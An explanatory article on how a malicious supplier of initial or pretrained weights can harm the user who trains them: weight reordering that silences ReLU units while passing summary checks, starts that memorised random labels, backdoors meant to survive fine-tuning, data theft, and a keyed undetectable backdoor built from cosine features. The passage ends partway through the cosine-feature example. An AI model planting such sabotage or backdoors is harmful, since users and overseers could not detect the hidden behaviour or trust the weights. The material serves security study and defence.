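# Attacks by a supplier of initial weights on a user who later trains the network

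## The supplier, the user and the stages of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does a job well, such as recognising handwriting or answering questions. The values that training starts from are the initial weights. Most people who train a network get these from somebody else. They let a software library draw random numbers, or they download a network that another organisation has already trained and train it further.

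The supplier provides the network's initial weights, and the user trains the network on its own data. A malicious supplier can choose weights that harm the user without taking any part in the training. In some published attacks, the network never learns properly. In others, it learns its task but also carries a behaviour that the supplier wanted, or keeps traces of the user's private records that the supplier can later recover. The attack's success depends on how much of what the supplier built into the weights survives training, and on whether the user notices anything odd.

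### One firm, one download, one training run

Suppose a billing firm has 20,000 letters from patients and wants software that sorts each into one of four queues: payments, complaints, changes of address, and the rest. It cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads one from a public site. The download contains perhaps a billion numbers, called weights, and the name of the standard design they fit into. Nobody can read the weights and see roughly what the model will do, as a programmer can with source code.

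The design, or architecture, fixes how the numbers combine. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. The last layer of the downloaded model predicts the next word of a text, but the firm needs to sort letters into four queues, so it replaces that layer with a new one that outputs a probability for each queue. The new layer starts from small random values, and the layers beneath it start from the supplier's values.

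Choosing the starting values is called initialisation. When training a network from scratch, developers usually draw each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread suited to the size of the layer, and set the biases to a constant, according to *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019). The firm's file instead holds pretrained weights, which come from earlier training on other data.

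Training needs a score for how wrong the network is. A common score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct queue for a letter. A network that gives four queues equal probability scores 1.39 on every letter, and one that gives the correct queue 90% scores 0.11. The training loss is the average score over the training letters. For each weight, the software calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.30, its gradient is 2, and the step size, or learning rate, is 0.01, one gradient step changes the weight to 0.30 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.28.

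The firm sets 2,000 letters aside and trains on the other 18,000, in batches of 32, for three passes. That makes about 1,700 steps. Written out for the simplest form of training, with *w*(0) for the initial weights, *g*(*t*) for the gradient at step *t*, and η for the learning rate, the result is

*w*(T) = *w*(0) − η [ *g*(0) + *g*(1) + … + *g*(T−1) ]

The supplier's choice of initial weights is the first term in this sum, and it also affects every later gradient, because the software computes each gradient at the current weights. A weight whose gradient is always zero keeps the value the supplier gave it. The standard example is the inactive unit, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on all or nearly all inputs and so receives no gradient from those inputs. Several of the published attacks depend on which weights training will change.

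After each pass, the firm measures validation accuracy, the share of the 2,000 reserved letters that the network sorts correctly. Because the network never trained on those letters, the figure shows whether it learned something general or only memorised its training letters.

Fine-tuning is further training of pretrained weights on a user's own task. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the supplied weights fixed and trains only small matrices added beside them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the user might train two matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A firm that uses LoRA therefore runs the supplier's weights unchanged in its finished product and adds the output of the trained matrices to theirs.

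### What the supplier controls

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate, divides the work of making a model into roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. The supplier is the model provider. The billing firm fills most of the other roles itself, as small users often do. The stages of the basic case are as follows.

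| Stage | At the billing firm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A published design, which the firm's own software builds | The supplier picks it; the user can inspect it |
| Initial weights | The downloaded file | The supplier, once, before hand-over |
| Data | 20,000 letters with their correct queues | The user |
| Training code and settings | Library, learning rate, new output layer, full fine-tuning or LoRA | The user |
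| Training run | About 1,700 steps, letters in random order | The user, who also decides when to stop |
| Evaluation | Accuracy on the 2,000 reserved letters | The user |
| Deployment | The sorting service goes live | The user, who also decides who may query it |

The supplier acts only once, before the user's training begins. It does not know which letters the firm holds, in what order they will pass through the network, what random values the new output layer will take, how large the training steps will be or when training will end. Weights that cause harm only at one exact learning rate would be nearly useless, so the supplier needs weights that work across a range of plausible training runs. It can practice on surrogate data, which it uses in place of the user's. A supplier who also provides code, an altered architecture or data has considerably more ways to attack.

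### Neighbouring attackers and the NIST name

The usual vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. Somebody who mails the billing firm a few hundred misleading letters is a data poisoner. Those letters influence the weights in every pass through the data until training ends. The supplier influences the weights only once, before the user's training begins, and every later step on clean letters can weaken that influence.

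The supplier can, however, set any weight to any value, which an attacker cannot do by supplying misleading letters, however many there are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that early work on poisoned pretrained models manipulated weights directly because fine-tuning easily overwrote behaviour that came from poisoned data alone. The firm can also read its letters, though this may take a long time, but it cannot read weights in the same way.

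An attacker who does the whole training is much stronger than either. If the firm sent its letters to a cloud company and got back a finished model, that company would see the data, choose every setting and determine the final weights, which no later training would change. Results from that setting can be applied to a supplier of initial weights only after testing whether the attack survives further training.

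An honest model developer may still deliver bad weights if it trained on web text that someone else had tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who could buy the internet domains that a published dataset points to and replace the content. The user receives the same kind of file as from a malicious supplier, but this attacker has far less control over what the weights contain.

NIST classifies a malicious supplier's attack as model poisoning (NISTAML.051), a type of supply chain attack (NISTAML.05). The classification mostly fits. Under generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues describe exactly this attacker, who offers a maliciously designed pretrained model to developers who build on other people's models, and they note that backdoors can persist through the developers' own fine-tuning. Under predictive AI, such as classifiers, they refer to suppliers who poison a model or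 its components "with malicious code", whereas the basic supplier provides only numbers, not code. Model poisoning also covers attacks on federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a shared model and some of them cheat, and a search for the term mostly turns up work on those attacks. The predictive part of the taxonomy covers privacy attacks only at deployment time, so it has no obvious place for weights prepared before training in order to steal the training data.

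### Aim, knowledge and later access

"A malicious supplier" covers attackers with little in common. Three things separate them.

Attacks differ in what the supplier wants. The supplier may want to sabotage training, so that the network trains badly or slowly and the user wastes money or gives up. NIST classifies this damage under availability. The supplier may instead want hidden behaviour, which NIST calls an integrity violation. This is usually a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. At the billing firm, for example, the model might send any letter containing a certain odd phrase to the payments queue, whatever else the letter says. Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. The supplier may also want the user's data, which is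 a privacy compromise. It may try only to find out whether a given record was among the training examples, which is called membership inference. For a firm with patient letters, that alone could reveal that a named person was a patient. A more ambitious attack recovers the records themselves.

Each aim requires something different of the initial weights. Sabotage must spoil the training without the user recognizing it as sabotage. A backdoor must survive fine-tuning and preserve ordinary performance, since the user would discard a model that performed poorly. Data theft can work even if the weights change a great deal, and it requires some change because the user's records can enter the model only through gradient steps.

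Attacks also differ in what the supplier knows, which Li and colleagues divide into the user's task and data, the user's fine-tuning configuration, and the defences. A supplier who knows that its customers sort medical letters can develop the attack using other medical letters as surrogate data. One who publishes a general model must guess how it will be used. A supplier who wants to learn whether a particular patient's letter was in the training set may already hold a copy of that letter and know nothing else about the user. Claims about an attack's power mean little until one has checked what the supplier is assumed to know, because an attack that works only when the surrogate data closely resemble the user's data threatens far fewer users.

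The last is the supplier's access after training. It may have no access, black-box access (it can send inputs and see outputs) or white-box access (it can read the finished weights, for instance because the user publishes them). Duddu and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees only the chosen label, the top few scores or all the probabilities, and by how many queries it may send. Sabotage requires no later access. An ordinary backdoor requires somebody to get the trigger into an input, so anyone who can post a letter to the billing firm could use its backdoor. In some designs, the fine-tuning itself sets off the behaviour, so nobody has to supply a trigger. Data theft always requires a way to get information out.

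A supplier with black-box access to the deployed model already knows its architecture and every starting value, unlike an ordinary outsider who queries the firm's service. The supplier lacks only the changes that fine-tuning made. If the firm used LoRA, the supplier has all of the deployed model except the small added matrices and the new output layer.

### Why the threat now centres on pretrained weights

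Few users need a supplier for random initial weights, because a library can generate them on the user's own machine. An attacker who wants to tamper with them therefore generally has to tamper with the library. Grosse and colleagues, whose attack rearranges random initial weights, justify this access by pointing to malicious code that reaches a machine through a download. In NIST's terms, such an attacker controls source code, which is different from supplying weights and gives the attacker more power.

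Pretrained weights are expensive to make, and users seek them out and receive them as a finished file from an outside party. According to NIST's taxonomy, building on third-party models is common in generative AI, and a small number of these models support many applications.

In 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that Cursor first continued the pretraining on a mix of data that emphasised code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Moonshot confirmed its part and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a public statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. So this is an example of dependence on a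 supplier rather than an attack. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor repeated the procedure for the next version, Composer 2.5, again starting from Kimi's open weights.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a Cursor employee publicly said roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and the rest from Cursor. A behaviour planted by the supplier would have to survive all of that further training, which is far more than a billing firm's 1,700 steps and far more than most published attacks are tested against. Cursor's launch post of 19 March did not name Kimi as the starting point. A co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. For a short while, Cursor's customers depended on a supplier of initial weights without having been told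 who it was.

Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations increasingly rely on pretrained models, but they give no figure. The Cursor case shows that the practice extends to prominent commercial products, though not what share of them it covers.

### What the user sees while training runs

A user with ordinary habits and ordinary tools can watch quite a lot:

- the training loss, step by step
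- the loss and accuracy on the reserved validation data, usually after each pass
- the size of the gradients, and whether they vanish or explode
- summary statistics of the weights, such as their average and spread, before and during training
- the share of units that output zero
- the time the network takes to stop improving
- for a model that writes text, a sample of its answers

All of these give some evidence of whether the network is learning the user's task, so they are most useful against sabotage. They are much weaker against a backdoor, because the billing firm's 2,000 reserved letters almost certainly do not contain the odd phrase, and the network sorts them as a model without a backdoor would. Li and colleagues point out that defenders typically do not know what form a trigger takes. Accuracy is almost irrelevant to detecting data theft, because a model can sort letters very well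 and still have stored some of them.

Even sabotage can be hard to notice, because the user has little to compare the results with. If the billing firm's model reaches 91% validation accuracy, the letters may simply be so hard to sort that no model would reach 92%, or a clean model might have reached 96%. The firm can recognize failure, since a network that guesses evenly has a loss of 1.39, but it does not know how low the loss should go. Grosse and colleagues say the victim in their experiments likewise knows neither the achievable accuracy nor the proper scale of the loss.

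Accuracy also varies between honest training runs. Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks per setting, identical except for the random seed, because the best accuracy for a task is a range rather than a single value. Even with the same seed, accuracy could differ by up to 2% between seemingly identical runs because of how graphics processors divide the work. A loss of a point or two would be indistinguishable from this normal variation.

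They also went through 115 relevant questions about failing networks on two popular question-and-answer sites for programmers to see whether the advice there would have uncovered their attack. In 32.2% of cases the answers pointed to a bug, in 31.3% to the data, and in 30.4% they suggested changing the model. The advice could have revealed the attack in only four cases (3.5%), and in three of those the user had described a network that was not learning at all or whose loss was diverging badly, symptoms the attack does not produce. The one remaining useful answer suggested checking the gradients on a small batch of data. The survey is from 2019 and concerns people who train small networks from scratch, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, it is plausible that people who get a disappointing result blame their code or their data before they blame the initial weights.

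A user who becomes suspicious of random initial weights can easily check them by drawing a new set from a trusted source, training again and comparing the results. The billing firm cannot do the same, because a proper comparison would need the same pretrained weights without the tampering, and only the supplier would have those, if they exist at all. The firm can fine-tune a model from a different supplier instead, but that model will differ in its architecture, size and training text, and any of these could account for a gap of a few points.

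## Initial weights that make training fail or generalise badly

Grosse and colleagues sabotage a network by reordering a layer's random initial weights after the software library has drawn them in the usual way. Reordering doesn't change the weights' average, spread or histogram, so a user who looks at those summaries sees an ordinary random layer.

*Adversarial Initialization*, the first version of the work by Grosse, Trost and colleagues, describes an attacker who wants to harm or delay a competing product. The attacker either breaks into the competitor's machines and replaces the deep learning library with a tampered version, or publishes the tampered version online for the competitor to install. The tampered library reorders the initial weights of every new network. The attacker can read the layer sizes and the learning rate, because every user passes them to the library, but knows nothing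 about the task or the data. If the attack succeeds, the competitor decides that the problem is harder than expected and either ships a worse product or drops the project.

Somebody who controls the library could also lower the learning rate or build smaller layers than the user asked for. The paper rejects these options because, unlike the order of the weights, users set those quantities themselves and would probably notice the change.

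### Two layers that cancel each other

The attack relies on inactive units, which output zero and receive no gradient. A toy case with two inputs, 0.5 and 1, shows how the attack produces them.

Suppose the library draws the weights −3, −1, 2 and 4 for a first layer of two units, A and B, and the inputs are 0.5 and 1. In a mixed arrangement, A might get −3 and 4, which gives a weighted sum of 2.5, and B might get −1 and 2, which gives 1.5, so both units are active. The attacker instead gives A both negative weights, −3 and −1. A's weighted sum is then −2.5, which ReLU turns into zero. B gets 2 and 4, and outputs 5.

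Only A is inactive so far, and B is more active than before. The attacker blocks B's output in the next layer. Suppose this layer also has two units, C and D, and the library draws the weights −2, −1, 1 and 3 for it. The attacker puts the positive weights on the connections from A, which outputs zero, and the negative weights on the connections from B. C then receives 1 × 0 + (−2) × 5 = −10 and D receives 3 × 0 + (−1) × 5 = −5, so both output zero.

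The second layer now passes no information about the input forward and no gradient back. When a whole layer is inactive, only the last layer's biases still receive a gradient, according to *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020). Such a network can learn which answer is most common in the training data and will give that answer for every input.

The same trick works on convolutional layers, which image networks use. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces an output map, or channel. The attacker gives half of the filters the small weights, so half of the channels go to zero. In the next layer, every filter applies its negative weights to the channels that are still active.

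A random draw would essentially never produce this arrangement. The first layer in the main experiments has 307,328 weights, from 784 inputs and 392 units. By the paper's formula, the chance that the smaller half of them lands in one block by luck is one in a number with about 92,500 digits. The user could therefore recognise the attack with certainty, but only by checking the positions of the weights.

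### How far below zero the inactive units lie

The sums are much more lopsided in a layer of realistic size than in the toy case. An example is a layer that reads a 28 by 28 pixel image and so has 784 inputs. Each pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 1/12, and the biases are zero. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the attacker puts the smaller half of them into one block of units.

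The lower half of that bell curve has mean −σ√(2/π), or −0.798σ, and variance σ²(1 − 2/π), or 0.363σ². Grosse and colleagues estimate the mean input to a unit as the number of inputs times the mean pixel times the mean weight:

784 × 0.5 × (−0.798σ) = −313σ

For the variance, write *m* and *s*² for the mean and variance of the weights in the block, and *p* and *v* for the mean and variance of a pixel. The formula is

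784 × (*m*²*v* + *s*²*v* + *s*²*p*²) = 784 × (0.637/12 + 0.363/12 + 0.363 × 0.25)σ² = 137σ²

which makes the standard deviation 11.7σ. An input of zero, the least that could begin to activate the unit, lies almost 27 standard deviations above the mean. Without the reordering, the mean weight is zero, the mean input is zero and the standard deviation is 16.2σ.

| Weights of the unit | Mean input | Standard deviation | Inputs above zero |
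|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random order | 0 | 16.2σ | About half |
| "Small" block | −313σ | 11.7σ | Practically none |
| "Large" block | +313σ | 11.7σ | Practically all |

A simpler argument gives the same answer here. If every weight in the block is negative and no pixel is negative, every term in the sum is negative or zero, so the unit cannot become active on any image. The estimate is useful when the block has some positive weights or the bias is positive. Neither the pixel values nor a normal bias changes the result much. The usual initialisation for ReLU layers sets σ to √(2/784), about 0.05, so −313σ is about −15.8, whereas the fully connected networks in the experiments had a bias of 0.1.

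The estimate also explains why the attacker needs no data. The user's images enter the formula only through the mean and variance of a pixel, and according to the paper, the ratio between these hardly affects how likely a unit is to be inactive. But the mean must not be zero, and many users subtract the average from their images before training. This makes *p* zero, so the −313σ disappears. The attacker would then have to rely on later layers, whose inputs are never negative because they come from ReLU units.

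Small networks are harder to damage by reordering their initial weights. The distance from zero, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so 14 inputs would give 3.6 standard deviations instead of 27. Grosse and colleagues tried reordering the weights of networks trained on a credit dataset with 14 features and a spam dataset with 56. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, although training took longer on average. Grosse and colleagues could still damage these networks by using an optimiser to find harmful weights instead of reordering random ones. The networks then either failed completely or reached normal accuracy later than usual.

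### Leaving the network partly alive

A network that learns nothing would make the user suspicious, so the attacker has to leave some units active. The paper tests two ways of doing this. For each setting, it compares 50 networks with untampered networks from the same seeds, recording the best test accuracy during training and when it occurred.

The first method, the "soft knockout", puts fewer than half of the weights in the block of small weights. On fully connected networks it gave the attacker almost no control, because no setting reliably produced mediocre networks. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, no network did better than guessing once the block held more than 30% of the weights. At 25%, some networks still failed entirely. At 20%, most reached normal accuracy but took longer to do so.

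The authors explain that a network recovers as soon as some of its weights have a chance of changing. The formulas above suggest why the change from failure to recovery is so abrupt. The second hidden layer had 49 units. With a block of 20%, the average input to one of these units is only about two standard deviations below zero, so at least one of the 49 has a fair chance of being active at the start. That unit passes gradients back to the first layer, the first layer's outputs change, and more units can become active. With a block of 30%, the average is between five and six standard deviations below zero, so in most draws no unit is active to begin the recovery.

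The second method, the "shift", keeps the half-and-half split but moves the pattern in one of the two layers along by a few positions. In a fully connected network, one unit stays active for each position shifted. The others remain far below zero, so training is much less likely to revive them. The attacker can therefore roughly control the effective size of the network the user trains.

The number has to be very small. Ten active units were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and twelve were enough on Fashion-MNIST. Below that, the damage was large:

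| Task and network | Untampered accuracy | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Above 98% | At most about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Above 90% | About 50% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 65% | About 50% |

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Guessing would give 10% on all three tasks. The 50% for LeNet is an average from one of the milder settings. A variant that applied the shift to fewer filters averaged 43%, and with a smaller shift most of the networks failed outright. Several MNIST networks also failed outright. The shift therefore gives the attacker more control than the soft knockout, but an attacker who cannot see the task still risks choosing a shift that has no effect or one that makes the attack obvious. Grosse and colleagues suggest scaling the shift to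 the size of the user's network, since people build larger networks for harder tasks.

Changing the usual settings did not restore the networks' accuracy. Grosse and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack with learning rates from half to ten times the default, and the best accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, against 99% for an untampered network. Drawing the random initial weights with a different standard formula made little difference. They also built a version of the attack for networks with sigmoid activations, which never output exactly zero. This version makes the gradients tiny rather than switching units off, and it limited MNIST accuracy to just under 70%.

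A few untampered networks also did badly, reaching only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, according to the first version. That is very poor for MNIST and suggests that these networks trained unreliably even without an attack. The average gap between attacked and untampered networks is too wide to be explained by unreliable training, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a more stable set-up.

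### An unremarkable loss

Under the shift attack, the user still sees the training loss fall. The active units train normally, and the result is what a much smaller network would have produced. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the loss curves with and without the attack clearly differed, but either could have come from honest training, and a user normally has only one curve to look at.

The test loss doesn't reveal the attack either. A network with only a few active units cannot memorise its training data, so its training and test accuracy stay close together. It looks as though the network is too small or the data too poor. Even if the user eventually gets good results by building a larger network, the attacker has made the product slower and more expensive.

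A user who asked for help online might not find the cause. In the paper's survey of online advice matching the attack's symptoms, the only useful answer recommended a gradient check, which tests whether the software computes gradients correctly. The check would pass under this attack because the gradients really are zero and the software computes them correctly. The user would have to notice the zeros while running the check.

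Another answer could have exposed the attack and deserves more attention than the study gave it. It suggested checking individual layers for activations that are "either all 0, or all nonzero", which nearly describes the sabotaged network. It had a community rating of 167, while the other potentially useful answers had ratings of 0 or 1. The study discounted it because the asker's network did not learn at all, but people read popular answers long after they are posted, and a user whose network had been sabotaged could easily find this one. The study shows that few answers point to the cause, which is weaker evidence about how many users would eventually find the cause.

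The attack is obvious in a picture of the weight matrix, which shows the blocks, or of the filter outputs, many of which are blank. Software can also count inactive units. Shuffling the weights within each layer undoes the damage.

### Weights that have memorised random labels

Initial weights can also be bad while leaving all the units working. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) investigated why large networks usually generalise well, meaning that they do well on data outside the training set. These networks are large enough to memorise their training data, and the training loss does nothing to prevent this. One common explanation is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of training on small random batches, tends to find simple solutions. Liu and colleagues tested how strong this tendency is by starting SGD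 from a deliberately complicated point.

The initial weights came from a network trained until it had memorised random labels. Its training set contained several copies of each image, each with some pixels blanked out and a random label. One copy of a cat picture might be labelled "ship" and another "frog", so the network could learn no general rule and had to memorise the label of each copy. Normal training then started from these weights, using the original images with their correct labels.

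Plain SGD then reached 100% training accuracy in most cases, about as fast as from a random start. Test accuracy was much lower, by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. The effect appeared in every combination of four network designs and four image datasets, each run five times, although it was smaller for the DenseNet design.

The network generalised badly because weights that had memorised random labels needed to move only a little to fit the correct ones. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the initial and final weights, divided by the size of the final weights. For ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, this ratio was 0.95 from a random start and 0.21 from the memorised start. Gradient steps shrink as the loss approaches zero, so training stopped at the first set of weights that fitted the correct labels. Those weights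 kept most of the complicated structure that the random labels had produced.

Most people do not train with plain SGD. They commonly add three things:

- data augmentation, which shows the network randomly cropped or mirrored versions of each image
- L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss
- momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next

Liu and colleagues tried all eight combinations on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. The table gives average test accuracy.

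| Training method | Random start | Memorised start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and L2 | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| L2 and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Augmentation, L2 regularisation or momentum alone removes most of the damage, and all three together leave none that the experiment could detect. The effects of augmentation and L2 are fairly intuitive. A network that has memorised exact images will get many cropped versions wrong, so the loss is no longer near zero and training continues. The L2 penalty keeps pushing the weights towards zero even when the network gets every training image right. The success of momentum is more surprising because it adds nothing to the loss, and the paper leaves the exact mechanism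 open.

Unlike Grosse and colleagues' victim, the user here sees perfect training accuracy with poor test accuracy. This is the textbook sign of overfitting, for which there is standard advice. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of online questions, 21 concerned overfitting, and for 43% of these somebody suggested regularisation or a related technique such as cross-validation or batch normalisation. A user who regularised would probably fix most of the problem without learning that the initial weights had caused it.

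Used as an attack, this method also requires much more of the supplier. Liu and colleagues built the bad start from the user's own training images, with random labels in place of the correct ones. A supplier in the basic case has never seen those images and would have to use surrogate data, which the experiments did not test. Pretraining on random labels may not be harmful in general. The abstract of *Learning from setbacks*, which investigates when this kind of start does damage, contrasts Liu and colleagues' result with other work arguing that such pretraining has positive effects.

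### Escape through label noise

Besides regularisation, which changes the loss, a user can escape from a bad start by adding noise to the labels. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) demonstrated this from a harder starting point than Liu and colleagues used. The experiment started with a ResNet18 that had memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 and then trained on the correct ones until the training loss reached zero, which left it with 48% test accuracy.

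Ordinary SGD cannot leave a point where every example has zero loss, because every batch then has zero gradient. Damian and colleagues gave each label a 20% chance of being wrong whenever the network trained on it, so the network could no longer fit every label and the weights kept moving. Without augmentation or L2 regularisation, test accuracy (the median of three runs) rose to within 1% of what ordinary training reaches from a random start.

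Random movement alone would not explain the improvement, since the weights could just as well wander to another bad solution. The authors proved, under technical assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, that training with noisy labels has a direction. On average, it behaves like training on a modified loss

*L*(*w*) + λ*R*(*w*)

where *L* is the original loss and *R* is a penalty on sharpness. A solution is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. When the learning rate is small, *R* is roughly a quarter of the total curvature of the loss over all directions. The strength of the penalty is

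λ = learning rate × variance of the label noise / batch size

so a larger learning rate or a smaller batch pushes the weights harder towards flat solutions. In the experiments, test accuracy rose as the curvature fell.

Momentum at the common setting of 0.9 makes λ ten times larger. The proof is about training with label noise, which Liu and colleagues did not use, so it does not establish why momentum helped in their experiments.

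This result is mainly a theoretical reassurance for users. Anyone worried about initial weights that have memorised training data can already use augmentation and L2 regularisation, which improve accuracy anyway. But the result shows that even initial weights that fit the user's own data perfectly need not determine the outcome of training.

### How far the attacks reach

Grosse and colleagues tested small fully connected networks and LeNet. None of these had batch normalisation or residual connections, which have been common in image networks for about a decade. They write that they hope to have convinced the reader that changing the architecture will not alleviate the attack, but their experiments do not support so broad a claim.

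Batch normalisation should interfere with the attack directly. For each unit, it subtracts the average input over the current batch and rescales what remains, normally before the ReLU. If a unit's input averages −313σ, subtracting that average leaves only the variation between images, which is positive for roughly half of them. The unit is then active again for those images, and the next layer no longer receives the block of zeros that the crossing relies on. A residual connection also helps, because it adds a layer's input to its output, so signals and gradients can get past a layer in which every unit is inactive.

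The published evidence is indirect, because it comes from studies of accidental failures rather than of reordered weights. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* reports that deep plain networks can start with inactive units, but that residual networks do not, because they apply batch normalisation before each ReLU. *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017) finds residual networks relatively insensitive to their initial weights, but it studies the spread of the weights, not their order.

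Normalisation does not prevent units from becoming inactive later in training. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) repeatedly multiplied one unit's gradient by 100 while training a small normalised network. Some units became inactive and others recovered. A supplier of weights could not interfere in this way, because it requires control of the training run. The reordering attack in its published form therefore seems likely to fail or be much weaker on a normalised residual network, although a direct test would take an afternoon and would be better evidence than this argument.

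Liu and colleagues' attack does apply to such designs, since two of the four networks they tested were residual networks. It is limited by the supplier's need for the user's images and by the user's normal training habits.

More recently, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, try to make ReLU units inactive by choosing the order of the training examples rather than by changing the initial weights. On a small fully connected MNIST network, ordering 100 of the 60,000 examples lowered test accuracy from 96% to 95% after five passes. With 200 poisoned examples added, accuracy fell to between 86% and 88% in most conditions. Reordering the initial weights lowered accuracy to 50% on a similar kind of network. The comparison is rough because the networks and training times differ, but it fits the expectation that an attacker who sets the weights directly can do more damage than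 one who can act only through a few training examples.

A tampered library remains a plausible route for this attack. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of attacks on the randomness in machine learning, includes weight initialisation among the operations that an attacker can influence through a compromised library. It calls the manipulation of randomness an unexplored attack vector "with no existing solutions". An attacker with this access could also copy the user's data, or tamper with the random draw to hide a backdoor, which most attackers would value more than a network that performs badly. Sabotage through reordered weights makes sense mainly for someone who wants a competitor to fail without suspecting an intrusion.

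Redrawing the weights with the tampered library produces another sabotaged arrangement, whatever the seed. To avoid this, the user has to draw the weights with different software or shuffle them after the library returns them. Shuffling does not help the billing firm, because it would destroy what the pretrained model has learned.

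## Random initial weights with a backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe random weights that carry a backdoor but still pass every test for randomness that runs in a reasonable time. They prove this assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. By contrast, Grosse and colleagues' attack reorders the weight matrices, and anyone who plots them can see the change.

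The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell applicants a service that changes a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. Testing the classifier on held-out applications would not reveal this to the bank, just as the billing firm's reserved letters would not reveal a trigger.

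### What counts as undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures that share a secret key. The first trains a classifier on data and returns it together with the key. The second uses the key to change any input, by no more than a fixed distance, so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Whether the backdoor is undetectable depends on a comparison with an honest training procedure. Let *A* be a test that receives a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

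| Pr[*A*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*A*(honest) = 1] |

is negligible for every efficient test *A*. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that measures the size of the problem. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other such power. A test that raises the alarm on 5% of honest classifiers would therefore also raise it on almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. It also guarantees that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test.

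In the paper, "white-box" and "black-box" describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor, whereas in most work on attacks they describe the attacker's access. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody can find it by sending inputs and looking at outputs, and white-box undetectable if nobody can find it even with the complete list of weights.

### Cosine features that all change sign together

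The white-box result concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It uses a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The weights of that layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. For an input *x*, each unit computes a feature

φ(*x*) = cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *g* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, *g*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. The output layer multiplies each feature by a trained weight, adds up the results and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

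The attacker picks a secret key, a list of numbers as long as the input and mostly zeros. It then draws each *g* so that *g*·key is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which changes its sign.

Suppose an input has three entries, *x* = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), and the key is (0, 3, −1). The table follows two features.

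| *g* | *b* | *g*·*x* + *b* | Feature | *g*·key | Feature after adding the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.905 | 0.5 | −0.905 |
| (−0.2, 1.1, 0.8) | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.637 | 2.5 | −0.637 |

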